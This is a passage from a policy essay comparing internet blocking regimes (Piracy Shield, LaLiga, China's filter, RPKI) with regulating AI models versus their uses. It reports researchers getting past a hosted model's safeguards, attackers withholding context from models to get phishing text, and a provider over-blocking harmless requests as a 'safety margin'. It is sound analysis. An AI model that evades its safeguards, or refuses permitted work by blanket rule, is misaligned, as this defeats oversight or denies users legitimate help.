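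Site blocking returned to Congress in September 2026 with two competing bills, which Van der Sar describes in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. The American Copyright Protection Act would cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which can carry a user's traffic past a local block. The DEFEND IP Act excludes VPNs and would let access providers choose the blocking method, but judges would have to consider whether a block would interfere with lawful material elsewhere.

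French courts already order independent DNS resolvers to block domains. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered resolvers to block six domains that streamed pirated tennis. Van der Sar's *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* found that the list had grown to 118 domains and that none had been removed, including one that the US government had already seized. Quad9, a resolver facing a daily penalty under the order, announced in October that it would stop serving France.

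### Russia's pursuit of Telegram

In April 2018 a Moscow court banned the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give its encryption keys to the Russian security service. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, told internet providers to block the app's IP addresses. Telegram moved to addresses at Amazon and Google, whose cloud services host a large part of the commercial internet, and sent the new addresses to users' phones through push notifications. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses, covering more than 18 million addresses at the peak. The blocks disrupted online shops, games and the rival app Viber, but Telegram kept working for most of its users.

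Roskomnadzor lifted its failed ban on Telegram in June 2020, by which time the app had at least 30 million users in Russia, according to its founder. A 2019 law made blocking more effective by requiring operators to install filtering equipment that the state controls, but officials still had to write accurate rules for it. When Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow down Twitter in 2021, it initially targeted any name containing "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain, and so also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com. In August 2025, Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp.

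### Football piracy in Italy and Spain

An IP address is a poor way to identify a single website, because most websites share theirs with others. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* found that fewer than 0.2% of domains had an address to themselves, and that some addresses served millions of domains. A content delivery network such as Cloudflare receives requests on behalf of many websites and uses the name in each request to choose the right one. If an access provider blocks the shared address, its customers lose access to all of those websites.

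Italy launched Piracy Shield in February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live football. Rights holders submit IP addresses and domain names to a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM, and access providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers review a request first. Sommese and colleagues report that within a month, a block on one Cloudflare address had made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a rights holder requested a block on a domain that supports Google Drive and YouTube, and both services failed for several hours. The platform also blocked a Google address that Telecom Italia was using to display its notices that a site had been blocked.

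AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so Sommese and colleagues used a leaked copy and checked it against two lookup sites. By June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses and 42,654 domain names. The researchers looked for other websites using the same addresses or names, then inspected those that responded. They found 510 live sites unrelated to streaming that the blocks wholly or partly affected, including those of an Italian car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Address blocks caused all but two of these cases. Hosting companies often give an address to a new customer after a pirate has left it, and the new customer may not know it is on the list. Domains affected by accident remained so for about 320 days on average.

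Nearly all of those 510 cases came from only 131 of the blocked addresses, so most of the addresses had no confirmed victim. The researchers call their count a lower bound because they could not see every website and did not test services, such as databases, that connect directly to an address.

Streamers also moved to new addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domain names for which Sommese and colleagues had records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the blocklist. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a University of Padua study that reported "some effectiveness" in reducing illegal traffic but could not measure the reduction. The system has kept growing, and had reached more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks in October 2026, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta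 alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million in a dispute over its refusal to take part. An Italian court upheld the fine in July 2026, and Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

Spain limits its blocks to match times, but they affect far more websites. They are based on a December 2024 court order obtained by the football league, LaLiga, and a Telefónica company that broadcasts its matches. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, analysed tests run on volunteers' devices between January and June 2026. OONI treated an IP address as blocked if more than 90% of connections from a Spanish network failed within an hour while almost all those from Frankfurt succeeded. It also counted connections that one provider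 intercepted with a false security certificate. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

About 554,500 domains, or 6% of those tested, were on a blocked address at some point. In a typical hour during matches, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. Cloudflare's main network accounted for 90% of the affected domains, and a single Squarespace address accounted for another 18,592. The affected domains included those of national branches of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo.

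These figures measure how many websites were affected, not how many visits from Spain were blocked, and many of the sites probably have few readers there. OONI used later lookups to infer which domains shared an address before May 2026. It believes it missed many blocked addresses, so the true number of affected sites may be higher. Cloudflare partly sponsored the research, and LaLiga disputes the study's methods. In *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*, Van der Sar quotes the league describing its blocks as "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services".

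That description is hard to reconcile with what happened one Saturday in November 2026, when the blocks took down the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet brand. The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). On 27 November, Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear a challenge from RootedCON, a cybersecurity association. The court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful, and they continue (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*).

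### China's national filter

China shows that a state can control what most people see if it controls enough of the network and accepts the damage. Its filter, the Great Firewall, forges DNS answers for banned names, breaks connections when it detects a banned name in a request, and drops packets addressed to blocked servers. *An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) reproduces the last method in its experiments. A few state-owned carriers run the country's international connections, so the government does not have to persuade thousands of independent companies to cooperate.

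People can evade the filter with a VPN, but many do not try. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free access to a tool for reaching blocked sites. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the students who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, the students developed a lasting demand for it. The filter may therefore work partly by preventing people from learning what they are missing.

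The filter also blocks sites by accident. Researchers who tested hundreds of millions of domains in 2020 found about 311,000 that China was blocking through the DNS. Roughly 41,000 seemed to be innocent sites whose names matched a rule. One was mentorproject.org, whose name includes "torproject", the name of an anonymity group. In 2013 the authorities blocked GitHub, which programmers use to share code, but restored access within days after Chinese developers complained.

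A government's filtering can also affect people in other countries. In 2010 some internet users in Chile and the United States received false answers for Facebook because their queries had reached a DNS server in Beijing. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) estimated that 92% of the measured routes through Chinese networks to popular websites began outside China. That figure shows how far filtering could spread, but it doesn't show how many foreigners have been blocked.

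### Disconnecting a spam host

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose servers controlled several of the world's largest botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs took evidence gathered by security researchers to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. They cut it off on 11 November. Spam worldwide immediately fell by between a half and three-quarters, depending on the estimate.

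No court or regulator had ordered McColo's disconnection. The evidence identified specific machines, cutting the company off would harm few lawful customers, and its suppliers could end its service under their contracts. Networks everywhere also benefited from carrying less spam.

The effect did not last, because the disconnection did not remove the people who profited from the servers. McColo briefly regained a connection through another carrier, which gave the operators of one botnet time to move control elsewhere. Computers in another botnet, Srizbi, were programmed to look for new control servers at a changing list of domain names if they lost the old ones. A security company kept the criminals out for a while by registering those names, but the botnet returned after the company stopped. Spam was back to about its earlier level by spring 2009.

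### Checks that operators chose to adopt

Email authentication has had a longer-lasting effect on forged mail. Email originally let senders put any address in the "From" line, and engineers later created three standards to check it. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that at least one of these matches the domain the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to refuse failing messages or send them to spam.

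Adoption was slow until large email providers made it a condition of delivery. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use all three standards, keep complaints low and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Google applied the rules to anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. It reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. Spammers can still register a domain and authenticate mail from it, so the figure measures progress against forgery rather than all spam. Strict settings can also block legitimate mail. When Yahoo told other providers in 2014 to reject messages that failed authentication, its users' posts to mailing lists bounced because the lists had altered or resent them.

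Engineers also developed a check that could have stopped the YouTube failure. When RIPE NCC published its case study in 2008, its members were still discussing digital certificates for addresses. The resulting system, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), lets the holder of an address block sign a statement naming the network that may announce it and the smallest part that network may announce. Suppose YouTube had signed a statement permitting only its own network to announce its /22 or any part of it down to a /24. Any carrier checking these statements could then have rejected Pakistan Telecom's /24, because it came from the wrong network, and YouTube's own /24 would have passed.

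By May 2024, signed statements covered more than half of the routes on the older type of IP address, and many of the largest carriers rejected routes that failed the check. Doug Madory of the network analysis firm Kentik found that failing the check reduced a route's spread by half to two-thirds. RPKI cannot stop every hijack, because it checks only the network named at the start of a route, and an attacker can forge that name.

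It also created a new point of failure. In January 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to enter Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC and published statements that made the company's routes look invalid. Other networks then rejected those routes, and many of Orange's customers lost service for several hours.

### Conditions for success

| Intervention | Imposed by | Is the harm visible there? | Lawful users at risk | Bypass | Operators' incentive |
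|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | US statute | Yes, once a court names a target | All customers, if intruders get in | Encrypted apps | Legal duty, some reimbursement |
| Pakistan's YouTube block | Government order | No, the address covers the whole site | All YouTube users | Other routes or VPNs | Legal duty |
| SOPA and PIPA | Proposed court orders | Only as a domain name | Other users of a shared name | One setting | Legal duty |
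| Telegram ban | Russian court and regulator | Only until servers moved | Cloud customers | New addresses | Legal duty |
| Piracy Shield | Italian statute and regulator | Rights holders identify it | Sites sharing an address | New addresses | Legal duty, no payment |
| LaLiga blocks | Spanish court | Rights holders identify it | Hundreds of thousands of sites | VPNs or new addresses | Mixed: Telefónica also sells football |
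| China's filter | The state | Often, by name or address | Many, at home and abroad | VPNs, with effort | State control |
| McColo | Its suppliers | Yes, at known servers | Few | New hosts, within months | Less spam and abuse |
| Email authentication | Industry standard, enforced by large providers | Yes, a check fails | Badly configured senders | Own domains | Delivery and less forgery |
| RPKI | Industry standard | Yes, the origin does not match | Networks with wrong records | Forged origins | Protection from hijacks |

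Collateral damage depends mostly on how many lawful users share the target. Even address blocking can be precise when the target is narrow. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined lists of addresses involved in attacks and found that almost half of the listed addresses that hosted any known website hosted only one. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied Snowflake, which uses volunteers' computers to help people evade censorship. It found that more than 80% of these computers were on ordinary access networks, where a block would affect less than 10% of popular domains. Fewer than 15% were on hosting networks, but blocking those networks would cut off over 80% of popular domains.

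An operator also needs enough information to recognise the harm. A mail server can check a signature itself, but a Spanish access provider that sees an encrypted connection to a Cloudflare address cannot tell whether it carries a football match, so it relies on LaLiga's list. Newer encryption can hide even the website's name, which LaLiga cited as a reason for blocking addresses.

Users who bypass a block weaken it less than engineers expected in 2011 if the alternative takes effort and most users don't care enough to find it. But one organised opponent can seriously weaken a block by getting around it for everyone, as Telegram did by moving its servers and updating millions of phones at once.

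Operators enforce blocking rules more carefully when the rules benefit them. OONI found that Telefónica, whose broadcasting arm had helped to obtain Spain's blocking order, was among the operators that carried it out most consistently. Italian access providers have to maintain a growing blocklist at their own expense, and Cloudflare has fought the Italian system in court. China overcomes operators' weak incentives through ownership and coercion, which a government answerable to independent courts would find harder to use.

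The industry standards addressed easier problems than the state orders did. Engineers chose problems, such as forged senders and false routes, on which nearly every operator wanted the same outcome. Copyright holders and content delivery networks do not share an interest in blocking football streams, so a voluntary standard for it would probably attract few participants. Where operators agree, a government can speed up adoption without designing the control itself. For example, the Dutch government put RPKI on a list of standards that public bodies must either use or explain not using.

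## Is a general-purpose model like internet infrastructure?

Lawmakers mostly left the internet's cables, routers and naming systems alone, but that precedent applies to AI only to the extent that a general-purpose model resembles this infrastructure. Thousands of unrelated products can depend on either one. But unlike a network, which carries other people's words, a model composes new ones. The comparison also depends on whether the developer hosts the model or lets anyone download its weights.

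### Carrying words and composing them

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about the bakery, and it falsely answers that the baker knowingly sold contaminated bread. If the accusation had appeared on the neighbourhood forum, the baker could at least have sued the woman who posted it, but no person wrote the chatbot's answer. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who warned that immunity for the chatbot's maker would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

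Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, so the baker's case would depend on who created the chatbot's sentence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), several courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court protected an open text box in which users described the flatmate they wanted, but not search tools that the site had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

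One argument for treating a chatbot like the text box is that it writes nothing until a user prompts it, and it draws on text that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines in lawsuits over the extracts they display or the search terms they suggest, and a language model also works by predicting likely words. The opposing argument is that a model can assert something found in none of its sources. That seems the better argument in the baker's case, where the chatbot made up the accusation. The argument for immunity is stronger when a chatbot accurately repeats a web page, and the Congressional Research Service expected the answer to vary between products and even between claims about one product.

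ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both thought its immunity should not apply when a service creates content with generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*. None of these remarks binds a court. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Reason opposed the bill, arguing that users sometimes defeat reasonable safeguards on purpose and that smaller companies might abandon useful tools over the legal risk.

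Two rulings by the federal judge Richard Seeborg on 24 March 2026 come close to a controlled comparison. Both came in suits against Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230 because "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim.

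Seeborg was ruling on allegations, before anyone had proved what the tool wrote. A company without immunity can also still win, as Meta did in June against the *Bouck* investors. Because they argued that Meta itself made the false statements, their case was a kind of securities claim that federal law does not allow under state law.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the wider question an issue of first impression, meaning that no precedent settles it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that AI companies have little reason to risk an adverse ruling on immunity when they can win on other grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried several defences in a suit against it, but not Section 230.

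The immunity has also become less useful in practice. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies will now have to fight long and expensive cases before an appeals court can rule that they were immune. The case concerned social media, but an AI company that relied on Section 230 in the same courts would face the same delay.

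A German court has made a similar distinction under different law. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Munich Regional Court had ordered Google to stop, reasoning that an overview is Google's own content and not a list of other people's pages.

These cases weaken any claim that an AI company should be exempt as a mere carrier, but they do not show that duties should attach to the model. A false answer may result partly from the developer's training, the downstream developer's instructions and the user's prompt. If the downstream developer runs downloaded weights, the original developer never handles the answer. Where the text appears also matters. Lawfare points out that when a user of the social network X posts AI-generated text, X is hosting a third party's content,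 whereas replies from X's own chatbot, Grok, are a harder case. A court can decide all of this by examining one statement in one product, which is closer to use-level oversight than to a rule about models.

### A few developers and no common standard

*What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, by Mallik Tatipamula and Vint Cerf in *Communications of the ACM*, compares AI with the internet, whose core protocols Cerf helped design. No company or government owns those protocols, and an open standards body maintains them. A handful of large companies control AI, which has no such body. Tatipamula and Cerf want to create one, and would put models in a layer below agents and applications.

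Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a veteran of internet governance, rejects the comparison in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He argues that open-weight models have nothing to do with open standards. Any engineer can use a standard to build equipment that works with everyone else's, whereas weights are one company's finished product, which others can copy and alter. Domain names need central coordination because each must lead to only one place, but Mok doubts any sane person wants "one world, one AI". He writes that to most people, AI is just an application that runs on the internet.

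A general-purpose model can be both an application and infrastructure, depending on who is describing it. A network operator sees ChatGPT as one more application, while a company that makes a CV-screening tool treats the model underneath as infrastructure. Solum and Chung advise regulating close to the layer where a problem occurs. That rules out using the network to fix a chatbot, but it does not settle whether to regulate the model or the hiring tool.

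A model-level rule is easier to enforce than one that thousands of networks must follow, because only a few developers make general-purpose models. These models lack a common standard, but that matters less than it would for networks, which need shared protocols to exchange traffic. An application can switch from one model to another, as the talking bear Kumma did. A single model is therefore much easier to replace than the Internet Protocol, both for customers and for people trying to avoid a rule.

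### What a developer can do after release

A company that hosts its model keeps control over who can use it, as an American order showed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations working on cyber defence. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

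Anthropic also made the repair centrally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

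No internet operator could have done the same. Nobody can withdraw the Internet Protocol. RPKI, the check on false routes, spread over years as one network after another adopted it. A model's host can also read what its customers ask, while a Spanish access provider often sees only an encrypted connection. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this policy has reduced customers' goodwill.

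A developer that has published its weights can do none of this, and a cloud company that runs the model for others can act only against its own customers. In this respect, downloaded weights are harder to govern than a network, where a company operates each part of the route.

| Property | Internet infrastructure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Carries other people's | Composes new content | Composes new content |
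| Operators | Thousands of networks | The developer or a cloud partner | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Design | Open standards | Private weights | Public weights, usually from one developer |
| View of use | Addresses, and less as encryption spreads | Requests and answers | Only what each operator sees |
| Repair | Network by network | Central | Each operator decides |
| Withdrawal | One service or network at a time | Within hours | Impossible for copies people keep |

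### Mueller's case against governing AI capabilities

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks regulators have misidentified what they are trying to govern. In the abstract of his *Telecommunications Policy* paper *It's Just Distributed Computing*, carried by the Living Library, he argues that AI is a varied set of machine learning applications rather than a single technology. These applications depend on a worldwide "digital ecosystem" of data, computing power, networks and software. He uses three case studies to argue that large machine learning applications have existed since the internet's rise and provoked the same policy concerns then.

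Mueller next examines five proposals for governing AI and maps them onto the four parts. He concludes that real authority over AI capabilities requires control of all four, which would mean "total control of distributed computing". He would instead regulate specific applications of machine learning, which he considers freer, less centralised and more effective. In a separate conference paper, *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) adds that restrictions across the whole ecosystem would burden free expression, competition and experiment, and that no state has authority over all of it.

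Mueller's argument is most persuasive against a worldwide pause. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause developing the most advanced AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replied by quoting Mueller's earlier paper. On this argument, a pause would work only if every government and every company in the industry complied. Rival states would be unwilling to open their software and hardware to inspection, each would gain by defecting, and the others could not force a powerful defector to comply. A working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

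But Mueller too quickly concludes that a government must control all four inputs. If a developer needs data, chips, networks and software to build an advanced model, a government can stop it by withholding any one of them. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that chips are the best candidate, because a regulator can find large stocks of them, count them and deny them to a buyer far more easily than it can control data or algorithms. Better software does let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips, which makes chip controls less reliable over time, but it doesn't make control of all four inputs necessary.

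Many model-level rules also require much less than control over who may build what. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can collect those reports whatever other governments do, whereas a pause can fail because one large country ignores it. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project objects that the programme involves national security agencies in reviewing communications technology before release. This is a serious concern about government power, but a government can run such a review without controlling the world's computers.

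The difficulty of defining AI also affects Mueller's own remedy. If AI is indistinguishable from the rest of computing, as he wrote in 2024, "applications of machine learning" will be as hard to define in law as AI is. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing rules for hiring or lending that apply whatever software a company uses. Mueller's argument supports such rules better than it supports special rules for AI applications.

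His argument is stronger for weights that are already public. To stop people running a downloaded model, a government would have to monitor private computers and network traffic or restrict ordinary hardware, which is close to the surveillance he describes. A government can disable a hosted model without these measures, as the American government did with a letter to a single company.

### The four conditions applied to models

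The internet interventions that worked best affected few lawful users, were hard to bypass, and were carried out by an operator that could recognise the harm and benefited from intervening.

Some of the internet's exemptions existed because companies didn't know what content they were carrying. That is a weak excuse for the host of a model, whose own machines process each request and generate each answer. But the host often doesn't know why a request was made. A request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from the engineer who maintains it or from a thief. Anthropic deals with this by blocking ambiguous requests, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and says many users have complained that the safeguards are too broad. In other fields the host has no equivalent signal. For example, it can't tell from a CV whether the employer will treat the applicant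 fairly.

Restricting a general-purpose model causes much the same collateral damage as blocking internet infrastructure. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, much as blocking a shared address to stop a football stream also takes down a florist's website. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access, getting Mythos back while the public was still waiting for Fable. The classifier caused less damage than the ban because it could refuse one request and leave the rest of the service running. A regulator that can order this kind of fix has a more precise tool than an internet blocking order, provided somebody still hosts the model.

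Users can also get around a restriction on a model, as they can with one on internet infrastructure, and for most customers this takes little effort. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld something that users could get elsewhere right away. Users could not replace a rare ability by switching suppliers. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. A rule on one developer's model therefore does the most good while few other models can match it, and much less once someone publishes the weights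 of an equally capable model.

Developers' incentives are mixed. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it at once, and Bove notes that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much ability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

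This resembles the email industry's work on forged senders, and the companies probably agree about the worst cases. They have less reason to agree about borderline requests, because a developer can win customers by refusing fewer than its rivals do, while no mail provider attracts users by accepting forgeries. Anthropic itself wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all developers of the most advanced models. For open-weight models, the law would have to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

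## What is the case for regulating uses and deployed applications?

Supporters of use-level oversight argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts outside the model, and that existing law already covers most harmful uses. They add that rules on models burden people who do no harm, and that regulators have good evidence only about uses. These arguments do not depend on whether a model resembles the internet. The main objection is the cost of overseeing uses, because only a few companies train the most advanced models but a very large number use them.

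### Harm depends on context

The best-known version of the argument from context is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). The two computer scientists argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and that an attacker can withhold this context from the model. They conclude that a developer cannot make a model safe against misuse by working on the model alone, so most defences have to be outside the model.

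Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email. An attacker asks a model to write to an employee about an urgent project deadline and tell her to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and only the attachment, which the model never receives, is malicious. To refuse every such request, a model would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. They would rather improve email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

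They see the same pattern in other fields. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards. According to research they cite, true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The argument works well for phishing, but it is weaker where a blanket refusal would prevent little harmless use. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, because these are a problem however they are used. They originally exempted non-consensual intimate images too, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They corrected the essay, but added that refusing to generate any nudity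 is worthwhile for many developers, whereas refusing to write any email is not. The amount of harmless use a refusal would prevent therefore matters as much as the information available to the model, and the answer differs by subject. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

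A host can also recover some of the missing context, because an analyst who looks at hundreds of requests from one account can judge the account's purpose better than a model that processes each request separately. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their own proposal therefore goes beyond use-level oversight, since the duty would apply to hosts whatever product the customer is building.

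Some of their facts are out of date. In 2024 they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. If that is right, developers have good reason to refuse more biology requests than in 2024, even though many of them come from honest researchers.

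### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's latest release supports part of the argument from context. On 9 November 2026 the company launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". As in June, Fable has the stronger safeguards and is open to anyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

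Fable's safeguards sometimes send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of its applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A verified security team using Mythos can put the same cybersecurity questions to the stronger model.

The two products have the same training compute, so a rule with a compute trigger would treat them identically. Their risks differ, because risk also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who can use it. Anthropic checks its customers, which gives it some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. A regulator who examined only the model would miss both the safeguards and the limits on access.

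The example does not show that risk comes only from deployment. Anthropic tested the previous version of the model for dangerous abilities and used the results to choose safeguards for each product. A model without those abilities would not have needed two versions. Anthropic also chose the safeguards itself, so a rule that applied only to the banks and hospitals using Fable would not cover the company that controls them.

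The distinction between the two products would also disappear if Anthropic published the weights. The routing happens on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so someone running a downloaded copy could leave it out. Nobody would check whether that person qualified for Mythos, and fine-tuning could remove any refusals left in the model. A regulator therefore has to consider what an open-weight model could do without safeguards, because some users will run it that way.

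### Existing law and sector regulators

Supporters of use-level oversight also argue that fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical devices are unlawful whatever tool a company uses, and that the regulators of banking or medicine know those fields better than a new AI regulator would. They conclude that governments should enforce and fix existing laws before writing rules for models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would not rely on use rules for the most advanced AI, but they accept that many foreseeable misuses, including identity fraud, are already illegal.

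Much of Colorado's new law on automated decisions is based on this idea. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) provides that using such technology does not excuse a company from its duties under discrimination or consumer protection law. The bill leaves medical devices to the federal Food and Drug Administration. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms, and exempts most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions affecting customers. But a lender that already sends a notice under federal credit law need not send another if that notice includes what Colorado requires.

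Existing law helps people less when they do not know that software harmed them. An applicant may have a good discrimination claim against an employer and never learn that a CV-screening tool ranked her last. Colorado therefore adds a right to notice and an explanation. It also directs courts to divide fault between the tool's developer and the employer, and voids contract terms that would shift one company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. A legislature can make all of these changes without regulating general-purpose models.

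Sector regulators leave other gaps. Companion chatbots fall outside banking rules, and most fall outside medical device rules too. A regulator that can order a hospital to stop using a faulty application may be unable to make the model's developer fix the fault for everyone else.

### Harmless uses and open weights

Critics also say that rules on models cover too much. A duty on a general-purpose model affects all its uses, most of which are harmless, and the developer cannot ensure that the model works well in each one. Critics conclude that such a duty burdens everyone and gives the people at risk little protection.

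In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) argued for regulating uses in response to a draft of the EU AI Act. The Council of the EU had proposed that general-purpose models meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, accused the EU of "tunnel vision" for paying too much attention to a new type of model and too little to how companies deployed AI in high-risk settings. One language model might search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays and detect toxic speech. Its developer could not guarantee that it would be accurate and fair for every use, or decide whether any of these products should exist. The same requirements would cover even an image model adapted to recommend clothes.

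Engler's solution was to require developers that wanted to sell their models for use in hiring, medicine, education or finance to give downstream developers the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The downstream developer could then test the model without paying for each request, remove parts of it or retrain it, and would take full responsibility for the finished product.

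This would help a careful vendor examine its CV-screening tool, but the original developer would lose the control over misuse and repairs that hosting provides. Many downstream developers are small and may not have the staff or computers to do the extra testing. Each transfer would also create another copy of the weights that someone could steal. Engler conceded that his plan did nothing about "proliferation harms", such as deepfakes and harassment, and probably made them slightly worse. He believed that no model-level measure could prevent those harms. Safeguards on hosted models can block some harmful requests, so his view is too pessimistic for those models, but it is closer to the truth for weights that anyone can download.

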